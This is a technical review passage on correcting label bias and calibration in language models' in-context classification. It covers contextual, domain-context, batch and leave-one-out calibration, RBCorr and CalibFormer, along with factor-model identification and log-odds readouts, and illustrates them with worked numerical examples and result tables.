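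## Contextual calibration and later corrections

A researcher who knew the size of an offset in the log-odds could subtract it. Estimating it from correct answers requires labelled questions, which many projects don't have. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) proposed estimating it from an input that contains nothing to classify. If the model still gives one label a higher probability, the question can't be the cause. They named the method contextual calibration and compared it to zeroing a weighing scale. It is meant to improve the model's accuracy, not to make its confidence match its accuracy.

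### Dividing by the answer to an empty question

In one of their examples, the prompt contains two solved examples, "Subpar acting" with the label Negative and "Beautiful film" with the label Positive, followed by the review to classify. Contextual calibration starts by replacing that review with "N/A" and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. GPT-3 then gave Positive a renormalised probability of 61.8%, although "N/A" expresses no opinion about a film. The next step is to repeat this with an empty string and with the word "MASK" in square brackets, and to average each label's probability over the three inputs. Call this average $c(a)$. For every real review, the method divides each label's probability by its average and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

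$$q'(a) = \frac{q(a)/c(a)}{\sum_b q(b)/c(b)}$$

Suppose "positive" has a renormalised probability of 0.70 for a review and averages 0.80 for the empty inputs. Dividing each word's probability for the review by its average for the empty inputs gives 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 for "positive" and 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 for "negative". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives "positive" a probability of 0.875/2.375, or about 0.37. The answer changes to "negative" because "positive" was less probable with the review than without one.

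With two labels, the rescaling cancels out of the log-odds:

$$\delta' = \log \frac{q(\text{pos})/c(\text{pos})}{q(\text{neg})/c(\text{neg})} = \delta - \log \frac{c(\text{pos})}{c(\text{neg})}$$

In the example, this is 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54, which again corresponds to 0.37. The method subtracts the same number for every review that follows the same solved examples, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. It has the same effect on the answers as raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.50 to 0.80. Domain-conditional PMI does the same division but uses a short generic prompt instead of the empty inputs, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense adapted it to labels of unequal length.

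The formula printed in Zhao and colleagues' paper applies a softmax to the quotients instead of rescaling them. The softmax selects the same label but distorts the probabilities. If the empty inputs give both labels 0.50, no correction is needed, but the softmax still changes a probability of 0.99 to 0.88. Rescaling is therefore better when the corrected probabilities will be used as well as the label.

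Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 strongly favored labels that were most frequent in the solved examples, came last in them, or were common words in ordinary text. On DBPedia, which sorts texts into 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". For one sentiment prompt, moving the threshold for Positive from 0.50 to 0.68 raised accuracy to 94%, so most of the errors on that prompt came from a bias toward Positive. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, before and after contextual calibration.

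| Dataset | No solved examples, before | No solved examples, after | Four examples, before | Four examples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 43.9% | 73.9% | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 22.0% | 59.7% | 84.6% | 86.9% |
| TREC (6 question types) | 47.4% | 57.4% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
| CB (entailment, 3 classes) | 30.4% | 48.2% | 45.2% | 60.7% |
| RTE (entailment, 2 classes) | 57.8% | 57.8% | 58.7% | 60.4% |
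| SST-2 (film reviews) | 71.6% | 75.8% | 93.6% | 94.3% |

Zhao and colleagues report a maximum improvement of 30 points, which matches the gain on AG News without solved examples, but DBPedia gained nearly 38 points. They also used the correct answers to search for the best possible divisors on AG News, and contextual calibration performed almost as well. These results come from a 2020 model that was not trained to follow instructions, and the method has helped later models much less.

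### Why an empty input may not be neutral

Contextual calibration assumes that a model without label preferences would give every label the same probability for an empty input. On SST-2 with one solved example, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A," 79.4% with "the man" and 79.0% with the usual combination of three inputs. The choice of input would hardly matter if the assumption held for all of them, so at least some must have given a poor estimate of the offset.

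Tasks with two texts present a bigger problem. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) discusses QNLI, which involves deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Filling both slots with "N/A" makes the question and sentence identical. The model may well assign "entailment" a high probability because the two texts match, which has nothing to do with the label word. If that probability is 0.90, a real pair needs more than 0.90 to count as entailment after calibration.

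On QNLI, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%. The matching "N/A" strings may not be the cause. Dividing by a high probability of entailment should produce too few "entailment" answers, but Zhou and colleagues describe the corrected answers as leaning towards entailment. The example is still a good reason to doubt that an empty input is neutral.

### Reference points taken from the task

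Later methods keep the subtraction but estimate the preference from something closer to a real input. Domain-context calibration, which Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, uses random words from the task's own unlabelled texts. If the texts have $L$ words on average, each artificial input $r_j$ consists of $L$ words drawn at random, and the reference is the average over $M = 20$ such inputs:

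$$c(a) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} q(a \mid r_j)$$

Fei and colleagues use the task's own words because a text's subject can make a model favour one label, which an empty input can't detect. They give the example of medical notes, whose vocabulary is associated more with "sick" than with "healthy" even when the patient is well. In a test on tweets, the open model GPT-J favoured neither "hate" nor "neutral" after random English words. After random words from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two classes were nearly equal in size.

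GPT-3 with eight solved examples had an average macro-F1 of 47.4 on three sets of tweets about hate, irony and offensive language. Contextual calibration raised it to 49.8 and domain-context calibration to 61.8. For GPT-J without solved examples, contextual calibration lowered the score from 56.0 to 30.9, while domain-context calibration raised it to 65.9. Across all tasks, which covered up to 24 datasets, domain-context calibration improved macro-F1 by an average of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. Fei and colleagues also tested the method's components on GPT-J. Replacing "N/A" with one random English word helped, using more words helped further, and using words from the task gave another large improvement.

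Random words don't solve the problem with pairs of texts. A jumble such as "that What old rubisco's the did Which?" is not a question, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that models find accidental relations between such jumbles and the rest of the prompt. Their own method, batch calibration, uses real inputs. It subtracts each label's average log-probability over a batch of $M$ unlabelled questions, so that for two labels

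$$\delta'(x) = \delta(x) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \delta(x_i)$$

The batch can be the same questions that need answers, so no extra runs of the model are necessary. About ten questions were enough for a good estimate. The table shows average accuracy over 13 language tasks, with one solved example per class in the prompt.

| Correction | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% |
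| Contextual calibration | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Domain-context calibration | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch calibration | 74.4% | 81.1% |

Both older methods helped the larger model and harmed the smaller one. Batch calibration also made results less dependent on the label words. When Zhou and colleagues used pairs of emoji as labels on RTE, uncorrected accuracy varied widely between pairs, and batch calibration recovered most of the lost accuracy.

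Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, wanted realistic inputs without needing a batch, so they used the solved examples already in the prompt. The model could copy an example's label from the prompt, so their leave-one-out method removes the example first. For each example $x_i$, it runs the model on $x_i$ with the other examples as the context $C_{-i}$. It averages the results within each true label and then across labels:

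$$c(a) = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{\ell \in Y} \left( \frac{1}{|D_\ell|} \sum_{i \in D_\ell} q(a \mid x_i, C_{-i}) \right)$$

$Y$ is the set of labels, and $D_\ell$ is the set of examples whose true label is $\ell$. Suppose six of eight examples are positive, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for each of those six and 0.30 for each of the two negative ones. A plain average over all eight would be 0.75, which is weighted toward the positive examples because there are more of them. Averaging within each label first, then across labels, gives (0.90 + 0.30)/2, or 0.60.

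Reif and Schwartz tested ten models on 279 tasks. With 8 or 16 solved examples, their method beat contextual and domain-context calibration by a wide margin and did almost as well as briefly training the model on 16 further examples. Contextual calibration helped little or not at all, and it often made instruction-tuned models worse. Reif and Schwartz suspect this is because such models rarely see placeholder text in training.

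They also measured how unevenly accuracy was spread over the classes by dividing the standard deviation of the class accuracies by overall accuracy. A model that is right on 90% of one class and 30% of another class of the same size has a value of 0.5. Uncorrected Llama 2 models with eight examples averaged around 0.4. The leave-one-out method lowered this value but left considerable differences between classes.

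### When the right answers are not equally common

Batch calibration treats the average log-odds of a batch as label preference. If each reading has the form $\delta(x) = a\,s(x) + b + e(x)$, as before, the average is

$$\bar{\delta} = a\,\bar{s} + b + \bar{e}$$

This average contains the offset $b$ but also the average shared score $\bar{s}$, which is high when most of the right answers are positive. Subtracting this average removes both.

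This can do damage. Suppose, for example, that 80 of 100 questions have a positive answer, and that the model is perfectly calibrated and has no label preference. It gives three levels of probability, and its log-odds average 1.88.

| Questions | Truly positive | Original probability of positive | After subtracting the batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
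| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The correction changes the 30 answers in the middle row from positive to negative, although 21 of them were already right. Accuracy falls from 86% to 74%, and expected calibration error rises from zero to 0.27, because the correction removes a true difference in base rates as if it were a preference for one word over the other.

Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, make the hidden assumption explicit. Their correction divides by the model's average probability for each label over unlabelled texts, $\bar{q}(a)$, and multiplies by the share of right answers that the user expects, $\pi(a)$:

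$$q'(a) \propto q(a)\, \frac{\pi(a)}{\bar{q}(a)}$$

Contextual calibration is the special case that uses empty inputs instead of the texts and assumes an equal share for every label. In the example, the average probability of "positive" is 0.80. A user who knows that 80% of the answers are positive would multiply and divide by the same number, so the probabilities would not change. A user who assumes equal shares would change 0.70 to 0.37, as in the film review. The 0.80 in the film review came from empty inputs and was plausibly a preference, but here it is the true base rate. The model's probabilities on unlabelled questions aren't enough to tell whether an average of 0.80 is a preference or the base rate.

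Equal shares can be badly wrong, as in TREC, where an equal share for each of the six question types would be 17% but only 2% of the test questions ask about an abbreviation. Estienne and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on TREC and three other datasets, and with only a few dozen texts, their corrections did better than contextual calibration. They also compared these methods with logistic regression, which fits a slope and an offset for each label to questions with known answers. They show that an iterative version of their correction gives the same result as logistic regression with the slope fixed at 1, and that temperature scaling is logistic regression with the offsets fixed at zero.

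Averaging within each true label, as Reif and Schwartz do, only partly avoids the base-rate problem. In the example, the average log-odds falls from 1.88 to 1.28, but subtracting it still moves the middle group from 0.70 to 0.39. That result suits a dataset in which half the right answers are positive, whereas here 80% are. Adding back the log-odds of the true base rate, log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, brings the middle group to 0.72, close to the original 0.70. Anyone using a correction from balanced data therefore still needs the base rate of the questions they apply it to.

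Zhou and colleagues' results are weak evidence that this matters in practice. In one variant, they multiplied the batch average by a strength chosen using labelled questions, where 0 means no correction and 1 means ordinary batch calibration. PaLM 2-S's average accuracy rose by only 1 point, from 74.3% to 75.3%, but its accuracy rose by 8.9 points on CB, 5.7 on MRPC and 2.0 on QQP, all of which have classes of unequal size. For PaLM 2-L, ordinary batch calibration lowered accuracy by about 3 points on both MRPC and QQP. Unequal classes are a likely cause, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

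### Three corrections compared, and whether they transfer

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, average each label's log-probability over 100 questions with known answers, chosen so that every label is correct equally often. They then subtract each label's average from its log-probability on all later questions. Using 500 or 1,000 questions improved accuracy only slightly more than using 100. They tested 12 open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, half of them instruction-tuned, on ten datasets.

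They compared their correction with contextual and batch calibration on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using prompts with two solved examples. The table gives the base model's accuracy and its change in percentage points.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Yes/No | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| bAbI (short stories), Yes/No | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
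| SNLI (entailment), 0/1/2 | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MMLU humanities, A to D | 52.5% | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| MMLU social sciences, A to D | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| MMLU STEM, A to D | 52.1% | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| MMLU other subjects, A to D | 68.3% | −9.5 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

On bAbI, the uncorrected model gave one of the two answers about 91% of the time, although each was right for half the questions. RBCorr made the split almost even. On MMLU, however, contextual calibration strongly biased a model that had shown little preference for any letter, probably because a prompt with "N/A" as the question lists no options for the letters to refer to. PMI with lettered options had lowered MMLU accuracy in much the same way.

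The three corrections helped the instruction-tuned version of the same model less. Its accuracy on bAbI was already 86.6%, and the corrections raised it by 2.1 to 2.8 points. On MMLU, none of them raised accuracy by more than half a point.

RBCorr did only slightly better than batch calibration on most Yes/No and entailment tasks, though batch calibration needs no known answers. But every test set had classes of equal size, as batch calibration assumes, so the comparison can't show how either method would do on a dataset with an 80/20 class split.

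Bhatt and Ivanova then checked whether a correction measured in one setting works in another. The new setting differed only in its dataset, model or prompt format, and kept the same type of question and model family. They counted a transfer as successful if it achieved at least 80% of the accuracy gain and at least 80% of the bias reduction from a correction measured in the new setting.

| What changed | Pairs tested | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy, all pairs |
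|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 22% | +1.3 points |
| Model | 1,008 | 10% | −0.1 points |
| Prompt format | 624 | 10% | 0.0 points |

The criterion is strict, since a transfer that keeps three quarters of a large gain counts as a failure. On average, a correction from another dataset was slightly better than none, while one from another model or prompt did not improve accuracy and slightly increased bias. Label preference therefore depends on the model, dataset and prompt as well as the word, and Bhatt and Ivanova recommend measuring it separately for each combination.

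### A calibrator for models and datasets it has not seen

In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (October 2026), Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal tried to avoid separate fitting by training one small network, CalibFormer, to estimate whether a language model's answer is right. They trained it on data from three language models and ten classification tasks.

CalibFormer tests the language model on the solved examples in the prompt. The model predicts each example's label from the examples before it. At every step, CalibFormer receives the probabilities of the two most likely labels, whether the previous prediction was right, and the probability the model gave to the previous example's true label. It never receives the text or the label words, so the same network can work for any task. After the last example, it outputs the probability that the model's answer to the new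 question is correct.

The table shows average ECE for four language models on a set of test datasets. Neither the models nor the datasets were part of the training data. The first three models were tested on eight datasets and Gemini on four. The solved examples were selected at random. The middle column shows ECE for the better of two ways to fit a single temperature to the same examples.

| Model | Uncorrected | Fitted temperature | CalibFormer |
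|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.067 | 0.045 |

A fitted temperature, which needs no pretrained network, achieves most of the same improvement over the uncorrected models. In a separate test, a logistic regression on summaries of the same predictions reached an ECE of 0.057, compared with 0.054 for CalibFormer. The main benefit seems to come from checking the model on the solved examples, and the more elaborate network adds a little. CalibFormer sometimes slightly worsened the calibration of models that were already well calibrated. On one set of product reviews, for example, Qwen's ECE rose from 0.049 to 0.054.

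In their transfer tests, Bhatt and Ivanova moved a fixed offset from one setting to another. CalibFormer solves a different problem. It transfers a way of working out a new correction from labelled examples, and it can't be used without labelled examples from the new task.

CalibFormer also never changes an answer, because it applies its estimate by choosing a temperature that makes the leading label's probability equal to the estimate. Suppose a model's preference for "Yes" makes it answer "Yes" to a group of questions, but "Yes" is correct for only 30% of them. The right correction would be to switch to "No". With two labels, however, no temperature can bring the leading label's probability below 0.50, so the rescaled probabilities can't express a confidence of 0.30.

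Removing an offset doesn't guarantee better-calibrated confidence. Dhar and colleagues also tested an earlier correction that, like Reif and Schwartz's, leaves out one solved example at a time. That correction raised Phi-4-mini's average ECE from 0.257 to 0.278.

### What a new offset or slope leaves behind

In the terms of the equation, most of these methods subtract an estimate $c$ of the offset, and some also divide by a temperature $T$:

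$$\frac{\delta(x) - c}{T} = \frac{a}{T}\, s(x) + \frac{b - c}{T} + \frac{e(x)}{T}$$

| Method | What it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Empty inputs | Offset |
| Domain-context calibration | Unlabelled texts | Offset |
| Batch calibration | Unlabelled questions | Offset, including any true base rate |
| Leave-one-out calibration | Solved examples in the prompt | Offset |
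| RBCorr | About 100 questions with known answers | Offset |
| Temperature scaling | Questions with known answers | Slope |
| Logistic regression | Questions with known answers | Offset and slope |
| CalibFormer | Solved examples in the prompt | Slope, separately for each question |

Neither kind of fixed correction removes the item-specific part $e(x)$. Averaging over swapped letters does not remove it either, although it cancels a constant letter preference without needing an estimate of its size. If the slope $a$ is zero, the reading does not depend on the shared score, so no correction can recover that score.

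Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied cases where a model gives the same answer to practically every input. They tested 20 pairs of label words on five models, three of which were diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Each prompt had the same number of solved examples for both labels, or one more for one label when the total was odd. With the labels "circle" and "square" and eight solved examples, all five models answered "circle" for practically every input. A model that does this still scores about 50% on a test set split equally between the two classes, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a model that guesses at random.

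Of 86 combinations of model and label pair, 45 had log-odds that collapsed onto one label. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45, and a form of PMI repaired 4. Batch calibration restored balance between the labels in all 45 but accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the log-odds had no useful relation to the question after batch calibration subtracted their average. Balanced answers are therefore not evidence that a correction has worked, since subtracting the average tends to balance even random numbers.

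Subtracting the average also doesn't guarantee a balance between positive and negative answers. If nine questions have log-odds of 1 and a tenth has −9, the average is already zero, so subtracting it leaves nine of the ten answers positive. Similarly skewed log-odds may explain a disappointing result in *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026), which tested two models on finding faults in computer logs. Half the cases were faults, but in 11 of 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the model labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of cases as faults before any correction. Contextual calibration reduced that number to 10, and batch calibration raised it to 12.

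The preference can also vary from question to question. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that many systems choose new solved examples for every question, which changes the label frequencies and the final label in the prompt. The paper therefore estimates a separate preference for each question, and does so without repeated empty inputs, which would take a lot of computation.

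Choosing examples for each question can also help the model. When Patel and colleagues added the three most similar past cases and their correct labels to each prompt, none of the eight combinations had an extreme share of fault labels, even without correction. Applying contextual calibration made the share extreme again in two of the eight.

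## What different answer words agree on

The corrections described so far adjust one pair of labels at a time. A researcher can also ask the same question with several pairs, such as Yes/No, True/False and Correct/Incorrect, and keep only what the readings have in common, which is the score $s(x)$ in the equation $\delta_v(x) = a_v\, s(x) + b_v + e_v(x)$. The researcher can rank questions by this score, but can't convert it into a probability or tell which answer the model favours from the readings alone.

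### What the readings leave open

The zero of the shared score is arbitrary, as the discussion of label preferences noted, and so is its unit. Take any positive number $c$ and any number $d$, and replace each score with $s'(x) = c\,s(x) + d$. The readings stay the same if the slopes and offsets change to match:

$$\frac{a_v}{c}\big(c\,s(x) + d\big) + \Big(b_v - \frac{a_v d}{c}\Big) + e_v(x) = a_v\, s(x) + b_v + e_v(x)$$

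In the earlier example, two questions had shared scores of 2 and −1, Yes/No had a slope of 1 and an offset of 0, and True/False had a slope of 0.5 and an offset of −1.2. With $c = 2$ and $d = 3$, the scores become 7 and 1, the slopes become 0.5 and 0.25, and the offsets become −1.5 and −1.95. All four readings stay the same. But the second question's score is now positive, so treating it as log-odds would give a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.27.

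The order of the questions stays the same when the answer words change, but converting scores to probabilities requires other information, such as questions with known answers. Suppose the answer is positive for 80% of the questions that score near 2 and for 30% of those that score near −1. These percentages can be used as the probabilities for those scores, and they would be the same if different answer words gave the same questions scores near 7 and 1. They measure how often such questions have a positive answer, which need not match any opinion the model holds, and they may not apply to a dataset with a different base rate.

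### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists have long used this kind of equation to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. In their one-factor model, a single unobserved quantity, the factor, contributes to every test score. The slopes are called loadings, and the item-specific parts are called errors. Cox (2022), in *Weak Identification in Low-Dimensional Factor Models with One or Two Factors*, gives the conditions under which data determine the loadings. One loading must be fixed at 1 to supply the unit, and the errors must be uncorrelated with the factor and with each other. At least two of the other loadings must also differ from zero, a condition Cox takes from a 1956 result by Anderson and Rubin. For label pairs, this means that at least three pairs must respond to the question.

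The estimate comes from covariances, which measure how far two readings rise and fall together. If the item-specific parts are unrelated, the covariance of pairs $u$ and $v$ is

$$\text{Cov}(\delta_u, \delta_v) = a_u\, a_v\, \text{Var}(s)$$

Suppose the covariance between readings is 2 for the first and second label pairs, 6 for the first and third, and 3 for the second and third. With the first slope fixed at 1, the variance of the shared score is 2 × 6 / 3 = 4, the second slope is 2/4 = 0.5, and the third is 6/4 = 1.5. Two label pairs would give only three measured numbers (two variances and a covariance) for four unknowns. Even with three label pairs, the three average readings are not enough to determine both the three offsets and the average shared score, so one of those four values must come from elsewhere.

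The covariances also don't determine the direction of the factor, because reversing the sign of the factor and every loading leaves them unchanged, as *Tutorial for Bayesian Factor Models* (2026) explains. With labels, researchers settle the direction by deciding which answer counts as positive, but that only works if the model uses at least one label pair in its intended direction. Cox notes that standard statistical tests become invalid when slopes are close to zero, so a label pair whose probabilities hardly change with the question can make the estimates look more certain than they are.

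For answer words, the most doubtful assumption is that the item-specific parts are unrelated, because "Yes"/"No" and "yes"/"no" probably share most of theirs. Suppose four label pairs each have a slope of 1 and an item-specific variance of 1. Averaging the four readings reduces that variance to 0.25 if the item-specific parts are unrelated, but only to 0.70 if every two of them have a correlation of 0.6. Adding more pairs with the same correlation could never bring the variance below 0.60.

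Three pairs can't test the assumption, because they give only six variances and covariances for six unknowns. A fourth pair gives ten measured numbers for eight unknowns, which leaves two checks. These can detect a quirk that two of the pairs share but not one that all four share. For example, if long statements raise the log-odds of every positive label, the model's response to length becomes part of the shared score. Even a good fit doesn't establish that the readings reflect only one quantity. *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (2020) shows that several quantities that influence one another can produce the same evidence as a single factor.

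### Log-odds before the answer appears

Using one label pair, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly measured which answer Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, preferred as it worked through a question, to find when that preference becomes stable. The main task asks whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model fills in a template that adds the numbers in three steps, states whether the total is even or odd, and ends with "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". After every token before the verdict, the researchers computed the log-odds of the two possible final lines.

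They defined the moment of commitment as the earliest point at which the log-odds favour the eventual answer by at least 2 (equivalent to a renormalised probability of 0.88) and never change sign afterwards. The lead is the number of tokens between this point and the written answer. They repeated the experiment with new prompt wording, with "affirmative" and "negative" as the answers, and with a task that compares two sums. A later replication used templates with stricter formatting. The last column of the table is for a simpler rule, which stops as soon as the log-odds reach 2 in either direction and have kept the same sign for three tokens.

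| Condition | Tokens before the answer | Lead | Lead, stricter templates | Simple rule picks the eventual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, yes/no | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 | 52% |
| New prompt wording, yes/no | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 | 52% |
| Affirmative/negative | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 | 51% |
| Comparison task, yes/no | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 | 95% |

Changing the answer words hardly changed the lead. But the template has the model write the total and then the word "even" or "odd" before the verdict, so the answer is already in the text. If the stricter templates kept that line, a lead of about four tokens may mean only that the model had already written "even".

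In eight of the ten comparison questions the model got wrong, the log-odds also settled on the wrong answer early, by 18.6 tokens on average. They track what the model is going to write, whether or not it is true.

The simple rule's results show that early log-odds can be large without predicting the eventual answer. On the even-or-odd questions, the rule performed at about chance. A preference for one label would produce this pattern, since it could push the log-odds past 2 before the model had added anything up, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation. They found that rules tuned on some of the responses predicted the answers of the others with 90% to 100% accuracy. Most of these tuned rules also did not apply until a late point in the template.

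### Almost the same log-odds, different answers

In the comparison most relevant to labels, the researchers kept the model's text fixed and changed only the string they scored. At each point, they computed the log-odds for the full answer line, such as "Verdict: yes", and for the bare label "yes". This isolates the effect of the readout, which the switch to affirmative/negative did not do because it also changed the prompt.

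| Condition | Points compared | Correlation | Same favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, yes/no | 250 | 0.998 | 100% |
| New prompt wording, yes/no | 250 | 0.994 | 88.8% |
| Affirmative/negative | 250 | 0.994 | 92.0% |
| Comparison task, yes/no | 192 | 1.000 | 99.5% |

Two readings can have a correlation of 0.994 and still give different winners in one case out of nine, because correlation ignores both the offset and the slope. Suppose the full line gives ten log-odds of −20, −15, −10, −5, −1, 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the bare label adds 1.5 to each. The correlation is exactly 1, but the winner changes in one case out of ten, where −1 becomes 0.5. The winner changes only when the log-odds are near zero, and these cases have little effect on the correlation, which depends mostly on the extreme values.

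Small item-specific differences could also reverse readings close to zero. A correlation of 0.994 leaves about 1.2% of the variance unexplained. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of 10, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is large enough to cause such reversals. The reported figures don't distinguish the effect of these differences from that of an offset.

With the new prompt wording, the answer favoured by the full line matched the model's final answer at 66.4% of the points, and the answer favoured by the bare label matched it at 65.6%. The two readings disagreed at 28 points, so the full line must have been right at 15 of them and the bare label at 13. With affirmative/negative, the split was 11 to 9. Neither string was clearly better, and a researcher could not tell from the log-odds alone which one to believe.

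The high correlations probably overstate how well different answer words agree. Both readings in each comparison contain the same word, so they are likely to share its quirks, which would violate the factor model's assumption that the item-specific parts are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues don't report scoring "yes" and "affirmative" from the same point in the same response. The points also range from undecided to almost certain, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

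For these reasons, they say they are not measuring a belief that exists independently of the verbaliser. Their log-odds are exact, but only for the strings they chose.

### The same information in different directions

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the model's hidden states encode the log-odds in the same way when the wording changes. They trained linear regressions to predict the log-odds from the hidden state at layer 21 of 36. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual log-odds on responses not used to train the regressions.

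| Tested on | Trained on the same condition | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, yes/no | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.770 |
| New prompt wording, yes/no | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.444 |
| Affirmative/negative | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.728 |

A single regression can work for all three conditions if its training data includes examples from each, so the conditions share some information. But it does much worse on a condition left out of its training data. Transfer was hardest to the new prompt wording, even though that condition kept "yes" and "no", so the answer words were not the main obstacle to transfer.

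Changing the answer words made predictions worse partly because it changed the offset and scale of the log-odds. A regression trained only on the original condition had a correlation of 0.742 on affirmative/negative. For log-odds of at least 5 in either direction, it predicted the right sign 81.5% of the time. Shifting and rescaling its predictions raised this to 93.9% but left the correlation at 0.742. The remaining errors are specific to the item or the moment.

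Pushing the hidden state along a predictive direction also had little influence on the answer. At layer 24, the strongest push moved the log-odds by an average of 0.115, compared with their average distance from zero of 2.58. None of the model's written answers changed.

### A latent belief inferred from many responses

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, are more optimistic about finding one quantity behind different answers. They collect written responses to many prompts about the same unknown fact, rather than reading token probabilities, and ask whether a single number can predict them all. They judge whether "belief" is a useful word for that number by how well it predicts new responses.

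The number $z$ lies between 0 and 1. For a decision $j$ with two options, the probability that the model chooses to act is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{act}_j \mid z)}{1 - P(\text{act}_j \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log \frac{z}{1 - z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

This is the same slope and offset as before, applied to decisions instead of label probabilities. The method assumes that the responses are independent given $z$, as the one-factor model assumes unrelated errors. To fix the zero and the unit of the scale, Smolin and Wilder ask the model to state a probability and assume that the stated number equals $z$ on average. Because this ties the scale to the model's own report rather than to the facts, a model that always states probabilities that are too high will also have an inferred belief that is too high.

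They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying a hidden opponent in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case had 16 prompts. Three asked for a probability, as a number, as one of five ranges, or as one of five descriptions from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision. The other 12 posed each of four decision problems in three ways, as a probability threshold for acting, as a bet, and as a statement of how much worse one kind of error is than the other. For example, acting when the probability is at least 20% should be equivalent to accepting a bet that gains four points or loses one.

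The researchers fitted the slopes and offsets on some cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the probability reports and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate when the researchers fitted the equation on two of the domains or presentations and tested it on the third. Adding a second latent number or allowing curved relationships did not improve the predictions.

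In the best models, one stated probability predicted nearly as well as all the other responses together. Smolin and Wilder measured how far each prediction exceeded guessing, which ranks pairs correctly half the time. If the full set of responses scored 0.90 and the stated probability alone scored 0.86, the stated probability would recover 0.36/0.40, or 90%, of the full set's improvement over guessing. In the best models, it recovered more than 90%. In weak models, the latent number behind the responses predicted less well, and the stated probability was a significantly worse summary of it.

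The fitted equation also gives the value of $z$ at which a model is equally likely to act or not. With an offset of 2.77 and a slope of 2, that value is −1.39 in log-odds, or a probability of 0.20. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models tested, came closest to the instructed thresholds. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B had different thresholds for equivalent problems, and models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. A model with inconsistent thresholds can rank cases consistently and still give contradictory answers about which ones call for action. Zhang and colleagues' readings showed the same pattern near zero.

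The results don't show that a belief stays the same when the answer words change. Every decision was a choice between A and B, and in the kidney disease prompts A always stood for acting. A constant preference for A would become part of the offsets, but one that varied with the patient would be counted as belief. The prompts also asked for reasoning before the answer, so a capable model could estimate a probability in its reasoning and apply the stated threshold. The agreement between responses may come partly from this written reasoning.

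In a further experiment, two models each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, and the researchers sampled five stated probabilities after each piece. The choice of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probability for a given case, which suggests that a latent belief in this sense depends partly on the model and partly on what it has just written.

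The two papers make compatible claims about different quantities. Zhang and colleagues measure how one state of the model divides probability between chosen strings. Smolin and Wilder summarise what many responses have in common, and they accept that their results do not prove that the model believes anything.

### Grouping free answers by meaning

The researcher can also let the model answer in its own words and decide afterwards which answers mean the same thing. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) states the ideal behind this approach, which is that a model's confidence should be the same for two answers, or two versions of a question, that have the same meaning. Adding up the next-token probabilities of synonyms serves the same purpose but, unlike sampling complete answers, requires a list of answers in advance.

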